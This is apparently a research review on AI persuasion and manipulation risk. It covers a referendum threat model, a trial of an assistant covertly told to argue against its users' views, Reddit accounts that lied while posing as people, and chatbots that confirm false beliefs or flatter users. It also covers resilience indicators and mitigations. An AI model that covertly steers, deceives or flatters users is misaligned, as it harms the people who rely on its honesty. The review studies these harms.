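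The human raters also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15 on a small sample of borderline replies, and agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below 0. The 30.3% figure therefore depends heavily on how one distinguishes, for example, a warning from an appeal to fear. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy, as long as the judge made similar mistakes with both models.

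### Filling in the threat model

Each design can supply evidence for a different part of a threat model. For the referendum on the gas contract, they could help with these questions:

| Design | Part of the threat model | Question about the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Capability and propensity | Will the model agree to pose as a resident and frighten voters? |
| Simulated users | Propensity over a whole conversation | Does it manipulate more when a voter resists? |
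| Trial that measures beliefs | The step from messages to beliefs | How many undecided voters change sides after one chat? |
| Trial that measures actions | The step from beliefs to actions | Does it get existing supporters to vote? |
| Trial against human persuaders | Baseline | How much does it add to what paid writers could do? |
| Experts with a covertly slanted agent | Influence on a few decision-makers | Could it tilt the energy ministry's estimate of what the contract is worth? |

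The model led elite debaters by 4.6 points and random members of the public by 8.2 points. The second figure is probably closer to what the model would add in each conversation in the referendum scenario, because the contractor would otherwise have hired 200 ordinary writers.

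## Do experimental effects carry over to a whole society?

Most persuasion trials measure what happens once a person is talking to a model. Before analysts can use such a result in a threat model, they need to know how far it holds outside the study (its external validity). Political persuasion seems to lose most of its effect outside the study, partly because few people have these conversations. Attachment to AI may behave differently. It grew over four weeks in a large trial, and a single-session study would have missed that growth.

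### What a paid study leaves out

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message before they can accept it. Researchers take care of the first step by paying people to take part. A campaign has no such help, and daily life differs from a study in other ways too:

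- Exposure: volunteers have agreed to discuss the subject, while many voters avoid politics when they can.
- Staying: a volunteer finishes the conversation to get paid, but a voter can stop after one message.
- Rival messages: a volunteer hears one side for ten minutes. A voter hears from parties, newspapers and relatives for months.
- Fading: many trials measure opinions minutes after the chat. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first, but only about five points remained five weeks later.
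- Trust: people may trust a familiar assistant more than a survey chatbot, and a stranger's text message less.
- Counter-campaigns: opponents can warn the public, or use chatbots of their own.

Trust could strengthen or weaken the effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against people's opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less than those who thought it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change an AI's mind, and it persuaded them more. If that holds for politics, the chatbots in the referendum scenario would be less persuasive if they posed as residents. But when Chen and colleagues had a chatbot claim to be human in half of its conversations, it made no difference to the results. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated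 Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that most research forces people to see the messages and does not measure whether they consider such outreach legitimate.

Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect from a survey experiment would survive in a real campaign of YouTube advertisements. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. By those estimates, a 20-point effect in a study could shrink to anywhere between 0.2 and 12 points in a real campaign.

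### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a less obvious version would change people's political views. Their study is the closest test so far of the threat that an owner could steer a popular assistant to influence its users.

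The researchers built an assistant and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three US states, of whom 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The assistant was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups, 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

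| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the opinion scale only just reached statistical significance, and the 1-point change in votes could be chance.

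The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a policy that touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the covert group had still never seen basic income mentioned.

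But lack of exposure can't fully explain the smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive a persuasive message was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no more. The covert treatment was also much weaker, because the assistant made passing remarks instead of an argument. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

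The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. They had planned a follow-up four weeks later but dropped it after finding such a small covert effect. In Chen and colleagues' study, the shift on the opinion scale kept 57% of its size after five weeks. If the open effect faded as much, it would fall to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still six times the covert effect.

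A pilot test in the same project makes the result less comforting. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to present social media positively or to be balanced. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slant that users don't know about can work fairly well when they discuss the subject at length. The main trial instead casts doubt on whether an assistant can slip a political subject into conversations about something else.

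The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the covert group trusted and used the assistant about as much as the control group did. Such a drop in ratings might worry a company with strong competitors, but a company whose users have no alternative could probably tolerate it.

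Velez and colleagues used only a written instruction, and a determined owner could also train the model to persuade. Participants had known the assistant for only a month and had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which may have made them wary. On the other hand, few people hold firm opinions about basic income, and the payments and prompts made participants talk more than they would have otherwise. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

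### Four weeks with a friendly one

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by AISI and Oxford researchers on "relationship-seeking" models, which joke, express feelings and act as though they care about the user. The team adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from very cold to very warm. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

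In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on average, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

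The researchers measured behavior as well as self-reports. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the group that had only one conversation, although people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Among a million users, that would be about 43,000 people. This pattern is an early sign of dependence, not a diagnosis. The month of conversations with warm models had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. The harm, if there is one, may be the loss of time people could have spent on something better.

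A developer who tested only first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model and miss the attachment altogether. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with moderately warm models, and that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. Unlike political persuasion, attachment can develop whatever the subject, as long as people keep coming back.

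### The price of a conversation

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to find people to talk to. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI, and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. They then ran a new advertisement offering people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

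One study estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. But it assumed that chatbots would keep all of their experimental effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1%, a figure chosen to be cautious. If both kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, persuading a voter would cost about $7 through advertisements and $340 to $530 through chatbots. The 14% may be too low for chatbots, since people who choose to chat are at least paying attention. Still, which method is cheaper depends on an untested assumption about how much of each effect carries over.

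Chatbots have since become better at the second step, persuading people once they are in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, they were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models were more persuasive than standard advertisements. But an increase in persuasiveness doesn't by itself lead people to start a conversation with a chatbot.

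Text-message campaigns also engage few of the voters they contact. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. If each conversation had the five-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues found, the campaign would have won about 500 votes. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

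### An estimate for the referendum

Analysts can combine these figures to estimate what the covert campaign against ending the gas contract might achieve:

Average shift = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts

Both estimates assume that two million people vote. The low estimate takes its engagement rate from the Wisconsin texts and its effect from a trial during the last US presidential election. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one participant in 25 in that trial moved to the candidate the AI supported. The high estimate uses roughly the effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial. It assumes a much higher engagement rate because fake neighbours would have months to make friends. The share of voters reached is a guess in both estimates.

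| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those who engage | 1% | 20% |
| Effect on those who engage, in percentage points | 4 | 20 |
| Share of the effect that lasts until polling day | 40% | 60% |
| Average shift, in percentage points | 0.003 | 1.4 |
| Votes that change sides | About 60 | About 29,000 |

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the number of switches in the high estimate could overturn a lead of nearly 58,000 votes, while the number in the low estimate would change the result only in a near tie.

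The high estimate is 450 times the low one. Engagement accounts for a factor of 20, the size of the persuasive effect for five, reach for three and the fading of the effect for 1.5. Even if researchers knew exactly how persuasive the conversations were, the high estimate would still be 90 times the low one. If only one more study can be funded, it should therefore measure how many people would talk to the accounts. In the high case, 240,000 voters would have to talk to them, or 48 for each of 5,000 accounts. The software could easily handle that many conversations, but it is much less clear that so many voters would take part.

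The formula also treats each factor as independent, which probably makes the result too high. Velez and colleagues point out that users who bring up politics themselves probably follow it more closely than most, and that such people's opinions are usually harder to change. The formula also leaves out the other side's campaign, but it leaves out people who pass an argument on to their families as well, which could make the true effect larger.

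For a steered assistant, the analysts need only multiply the 1-point effect in Velez and colleagues' trial by the share of voters who use the assistant. That effect already averages in people who never saw a persuasive message, so multiplying it by the share exposed would count exposure twice. If 40% of voters use the assistant, the shift is 0.4 points, or 8,000 votes. The trial's margin of error would allow anything from a loss of about 13,000 votes to a gain of about 30,000. That range doesn't include the added uncertainty about whether a result on basic income applies to a gas contract.

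### Points on a scale are not votes

The effect in the formula has to be a change in votes, but many trials report effects as points on an opinion scale. Suppose ten voters rate the gas contract from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 votes to keep it. Raising every rating by ten points changes no votes if five voters start at 20 and five at 80, but it changes all ten votes if everyone starts at 45.

That is how a shift of half a point on a five-point scale could become 21 percentage points in Velez and colleagues' hypothetical vote. The conversion depends on how many people are near the middle and on the researchers' rule of counting neutral answers as votes against the policy. A country that had argued about its gas contract for a year might have far fewer people in the middle, so the same shift in opinion might change far fewer votes.

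People who say they will vote for a candidate may not do so. In the election trial, one in ten participants in Canada and Poland told researchers they had switched to the AI's candidate, but this was before friends, rival campaigns or second thoughts could change their minds. A scale of support can also miss changes in confidence that might affect whether people vote. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but didn't make anyone more confident. An unsure supporter might stay at home on polling day without changing sides.

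### What real elections can tell us

Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterms and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

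This is good evidence against the idea that an AI technique can win elections by itself. It is much weaker evidence against a one-point effect, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements, and results for advertisements made with AI may not apply to conversations with an AI. Taylor's large victory in Wisconsin is not good evidence that AI works either, because nobody knows how she would have done without the texts.

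Tadepalli also notes that none of the foreign operations in OpenAI's first report rose above category two on the Breakout Scale. That evidence is out of date, because the Iranian and Russian operations described earlier spread much further. Their wide reach doesn't prove that they persuaded anyone, though.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a cautious conclusion from the strong effects in experiments and the weak ones in the real world. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that models can change minds but calls this the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these difficulties to limit good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories, as much as bad ones.

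Small effects can still decide close votes, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If the referendum ended 50.3% to 49.7%, about 6,000 voters changing sides would reverse it, and that number is well within the range of the estimate. But any campaign that moves a few thousand people could do the same, even with ordinary leaflets, so this doesn't show that AI adds much to what campaigns could already do. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* attributes the added danger to the scale, speed and coordination with which people can use AI-generated content.

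Small groups are a better counterexample to Simon's argument. A ministry's analysts who use an AI agent all day are already paying attention to it, and participants in the trial with causal analysts usually followed the AI's advice. If a few dozen experts decide what the gas contract is worth, influencing that decision doesn't require winning over a million voters.

The attention bottleneck also disappears when voters come to the chatbot themselves, because they supply the attention that a campaign would otherwise have to buy. In the last week of September 2026, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Those shares are small, but out of every 100 million conversations they would come to 510,000 and about 10,000. People who ask a chatbot how to vote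 may also not have made up their minds.

Political campaigns are paying attention to chatbots. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on how chatbots answered questions about a Senate race in Georgia. The chatbots repeatedly drew on Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. A campaign that writes its website for chatbots can reach voters who would never open its text messages. Campaigns can also learn from voters whom their own chatbots fail to persuade. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that these chatbots collect data on what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages.

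Simon's argument is therefore strong for outsiders who have to start the conversation, but weaker for the owner of an assistant that people already consult, or for anyone who can influence the sources it uses. In those last two cases, the social media pilot may be a better guide than the 1-point result, because the pilot's users were discussing the subject rather than coming across it in passing.

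### Why direct tests are rare

The most informative experiment would be a covert campaign in a real referendum, with some towns left out for comparison. No ethics board should approve it, because it could change the referendum's result and the voters wouldn't have agreed to take part. Researchers can ask for consent, as Velez and colleagues did, but then participants know that someone may try to persuade them.

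Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts, without users' consent, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's real users. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the study unethical but more realistic because of it, as real manipulators won't follow research rules either. That is a fair point, but members of a forum for changing one's mind are hardly typical voters. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the laboratory results.

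Real campaigns could supply better evidence, but they rarely keep a comparison group. Voters who reply to a chatbot differ from those who ignore it, so comparing the two shows little about the chatbot's effect. Investigators of foreign influence operations often can't even tell who saw the material.

A campaign that already plans to use chatbots could help researchers measure these effects without exposing anyone to extra manipulation. It could randomly leave some voters off its list, but if only 1% of those contacted replied, a 20-point effect on them would change the average by only 0.2 points. In Wisconsin, leaving out a tenth of the list would have let researchers reliably detect a change in turnout only if it was about 0.45 points or more. A better design would send everyone the same opening text, then randomly give those who replied either the persuasive chatbot or one that only answered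 practical questions about voting. With 10,000 replies, researchers could use public voting records to detect a difference in turnout of about three points, but they would have to ask people which candidate they chose.

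## How can societal resilience be measured?

Researchers have two main ways to measure a society's resilience to AI. They can collect indicators of how well a country would withstand a particular threat, or study people who already use AI and look for changes in how they think, write and work. Indicators are fairly plentiful for cyberattacks but scarce for manipulation. Data on real AI use measure diffuse harms more directly, but a few companies hold most of this data.

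### From the model to the society

Suppose a new model helps criminals break into hospital networks. Hospitals that keep offline backups might lose a few days' work in an attack, but in a country whose hospitals have no backups, patients might wait months for operations. A developer that tests the model before release will get the same result for both countries.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure the difference. A government could use the framework to find its weak points, and a developer could use it to decide how cautious a model should be in a badly prepared country. The framework has three categories of indicator:

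- Vulnerability: background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services
- Coping capacity: resources for responding and recovering in the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as an emergency response team
- Adaptive capacity: policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term, such as training more security staff

The categories overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, is a background condition that also limits how well a country copes with an epidemic. Gandhi and colleagues considered separating vulnerability from coping by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing, but decided this would be too hard to apply. The division is also partly a matter of choice, since an earlier abstract of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* used "resilience capital" and "transformation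 potential" instead of coping and adaptation.

An analyst chooses indicators by identifying which features of a society would reduce or worsen a harm, then finding a measurable proxy for each. The choice therefore depends on the threat model. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to something. A country that is well prepared for cyberattacks can still be badly prepared for covert influence campaigns.

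Simons and colleagues also discuss the objection that talk of resilience makes the spread of AI seem inevitable and leaves the public to adjust to it. They adapt the framework to assess companies instead. A company increases vulnerability when society comes to depend on its AI agents, and increases coping capacity when it gives customers tools for detecting failures. This only partly answers the objection, because they tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, and a company's documents probably describe its safeguards better than its failures.

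### Australia and cyberattacks

Gandhi and colleagues tested their framework on Australia, using public data. This is part of what they found for cyberattacks, with the judgements an analyst would still have to make:

| Category | What the data show | What an analyst must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use is at 97.1% | How badly people would manage without it |
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had a cyberattack, against an OECD average of 19.5% | Whether Australian firms suffer more attacks or notice more of them |
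| Coping | 1.8 million developers use GitHub, a site for sharing code | How many of them could help stop an attack |
| Coping | A national centre responds to incidents around the clock | How many large attacks it could handle at once |
| Adaptation | 70% of businesses report taking preventive measures | Whether these would stop an attacker who uses AI |
| Adaptation | Only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, though a UN agency's index puts Australia in its top tier | Which of these says more about the country's defences |

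Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable figures for other countries, so they could only suggest likely weaknesses, including government security practices and a shortage of qualified staff. One entry in their table for chemical and biological threats is a B-minus that Claude gave Australia's emergency plan when grading it against a NATO standard.

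A real failure can be more informative than any of these indicators. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than A$1 billion. Investigators could use the outage to find out which services had a working backup, something they can't learn by counting developers.

The framework doesn't yet cover manipulation. For the gas-contract referendum, analysts might measure how quickly the electoral commission can check a rumour and publish a correction. Trust would be harder to interpret, because people who trust the commission are more likely to believe its corrections, but people who trust everyone are easier to fool. Analysts also have little evidence to guide their choice of indicators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists media literacy among the possible defences against manipulation but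 finds little concrete evidence on how effective any measures to build resilience to AI are. An index that counted media-literacy lessons could therefore rise without the country becoming any harder to manipulate.

### Why a single score can mislead

A composite indicator combines several measurements into one score, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets. For example, the 70% of Australian businesses with preventive measures and the 15% of government bodies that met their requirements average about 43% when weighted equally. The average falls to 29% if government counts three times as much as business, and rises to 56% if business counts three times as much as government. The two figures also measure different things, since taking some precautions is much easier than meeting a full set of requirements.

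An average score can also hide a weakness that matters more than the strengths. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A good score for the airports alone would have been a poor guide to whether flights would run on time.

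Proxies can become less useful once governments try to improve their scores. Publishing a security strategy is easier than replacing old software in hundreds of offices, and an index that gives points for strategies will show progress whether or not the software is replaced. Much of the data is also old. The 70% figure comes from a survey covering 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT.

Trends that began before AI also make its effects harder to measure. Suppose trust in a country's courts fell by one percentage point a year for a decade before chatbots, and has fallen by two points a year since. Only the extra point needs a new explanation, which might be a scandal or a recession rather than AI. Researchers could compare regions where people adopted chatbots early with regions where they adopted them late. A faster fall in the early regions would be some evidence that AI contributed, but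 much weaker evidence if trust was already falling faster there before chatbots arrived.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups looked for harm in real AI use. For *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read and rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

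- Reality distortion: the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude "confirms" that the secret services are following them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

The researchers mainly rated the potential for these distortions, because a transcript rarely shows a person's real values or what they did next. They also looked for conditions that might increase the risk, including dependence on the AI and vulnerabilities such as a mental health crisis. To show what the rates could mean for a large chatbot, they assumed 100 million conversations a day. The last two rows below extend their calculation to conversations with signs of actual harm.

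| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations per day out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk also varied by subject. There was at least moderate potential for some distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software.

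The share of conversations affected doesn't show how many people are affected, however. Suppose every user has 200 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations have severe potential for reality distortion. If these conversations occur at random, about 14% of users will have at least one in a year. If they all occur among users who have 50 each, only 0.3% of users will be affected, but those users will be in much more trouble. The study can't distinguish these cases because it looked at each conversation separately.

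The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level could turn "moderate" into "severe". Other companies' models may have quite different rates.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people were leaving ratings.

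Companies that rely on satisfaction scores can miss disempowerment. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. They gave fewer thumbs-ups when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but not when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

### Do people start to write and think alike?

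The Anthropic Institute asks in its agenda how to measure "large-scale changes in beliefs, writing style, and problem-solving approaches" that result from many people using the same few models. So far, the evidence is best for writing style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. It also describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made stories individually better but more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that styles converge even when people use models from different companies, so buying models from several suppliers might not help much.

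*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses mathematical models to study how this could happen. For example, one writer's sentences might average 30 words and another's 10, while both use a language model that averages 20. If each writer moves a fifth of the way towards the model's average with every text, the gap between them shrinks from 20 words to about two after ten texts. If the model adapts to each writer instead, much of the gap can remain.

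People can use similar wording without thinking alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site. The wording of the code had become more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that people were solving the problems in more similar ways. This is a reason to judge residents' letters by their arguments rather than their wording.

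Beliefs are harder to measure, since people may agree because they are right. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of AI's influence. Researchers could record which factual questions popular models get wrong, then ask the public the same questions every year. If heavy users increasingly gave the models' wrong answers and other people didn't, AI would be a likely cause.

### Are people losing skills?

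The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced colonoscopy doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps find growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. *Brainrot* (2026) treats this as a substantial loss of ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is more cautious, because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two other measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

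Comparing people's skill before and after they use AI is not enough to show that AI caused a loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill as the difference between how well people decide without AI after using it repeatedly and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. If similar doctors who never had the AI had dropped from 28.4% to 25% over the same period, the loss caused by AI would be 2.6 percentage points, not six.

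Experiments suggest that how people use AI affects their skills. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, summarised in *Brainrot*, 52 novice programmers worked with or without AI. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it, but how much they had reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how people use AI.

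Measures of resilience should track the skills people would need if an AI system failed, such as managing hospital beds by hand. Not every lost skill makes a society weaker. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

### What counts as early warning, and who holds the data

An early warning has to appear while people can still do something about the harm, and should be strongest where they use AI most. As with the referendum indicators, researchers have to start measuring early enough to know what is normal. Some possible signals are:

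| Possible harm | Early warning | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The same users bring more and more personal decisions to an assistant | AI companies |
| Shared mistakes | Heavy users increasingly make the same errors as popular models | Survey organisations |
| Lost skills | Staff do worse in drills without AI than similar staff who never used it | Employers and professional bodies |
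| Overloaded offices | Waiting times grow fastest where the most AI-written letters arrive | Public bodies |

Each data holder sees only part of the pathway from AI use to its effects. An AI company can see that a nurse asked about a patient but not what happened to the patient, while the hospital may know what happened but not what the nurse asked. Data on AI use are the hardest for outsiders to get. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommended that companies let users donate their conversations to researchers, publish statistics on use, and share more data with researchers directly.

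Anthropic has since tried direct sharing. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only categories and totals, not the conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but the teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

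The method can exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns in its appendix on the pilot that Claude will find a problem, however minor, in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one. *Who's in Charge?* avoids this because its scale includes "none". Outside researchers can't read the conversations to check for such errors. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

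The pilot would also have missed several of the early warnings. It excluded business customers, and therefore most official use of Claude in hospitals, banks and ministries. Each study drew a new sample, so nobody could follow the same users over time. Caution about following users is justified, because a year of someone's conversations is much easier to trace to them than a single conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists privacy and the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings among the main obstacles to tracking AI use. The Anthropic Institute says it will try to give early warning of disruption, but the regular data it has promised are mainly about work and the economy, not beliefs or reasoning.

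Volunteers could help fill some of these gaps by sharing a year of their conversations with every assistant they use and taking a test of unaided reasoning at the start and end of the year. People who agree to this are unlikely to be typical, but researchers could estimate how much they differ from other users by comparing them with the companies' overall figures.

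## Which mitigations follow from these threat models?

The right mitigation depends mostly on where the harm comes from. Suppose a chatbot is giving voters one-sided arguments about the gas contract. If a foreign contractor is behind the arguments, the developer can close the contractor's accounts. If the chatbot's owner wrote a hidden instruction, closing accounts won't help, because the owner decides which accounts to close. And if the chatbot has simply learned to agree with whoever is asking, there is no account to close, so the developer has to retrain it.

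| Source of the harm | Remedy that fits | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse a model | Account monitoring and shared threat intelligence | The operator runs a downloaded model |
| An owner steers an assistant | Disclosure of its purpose, and outside audits | The owner hides the instruction from the auditors |
| A product learns to please | Changes to training and design | Users move to a rival that flatters them more |
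| Ordinary use strains an institution | Spare capacity, fallback procedures and identity checks | Nobody wants to pay for capacity that stands idle |

Google DeepMind lists several measures against misuse, including safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). An operator banned by one developer can open an account with another, so developers also need to share what they find, such as payment details or phrases the operation reuses. Social media platforms can see the accounts that publish the material, but developers usually can't. If the operator downloads a model, only the platforms can still monitor the operation. It is hard to measure how well these mitigations work because developers can count the operations they ban but not the ones they miss.

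Identity checks would only partly relieve the overloaded planning office, which received 1,600 submissions a month and could handle 1,000. If 200 of the 1,600 came from invented people, checks would remove those, but the backlog would still grow by 400 a month because the rest came from real residents who are entitled to write. The office needs more staff or better tools. The hospitals that share bed-management software need regular practice at working without it.

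### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more general way to look for remedies. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety work concentrates on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the available capabilities as given and acts on the other three:

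- Avoid: make the harmful use harder or more costly.
- Defend: reduce the chance that the use leads to a first harm.
- Remedy: limit the damage once the first harm has occurred.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that anyone who buys stolen files can't trust them.

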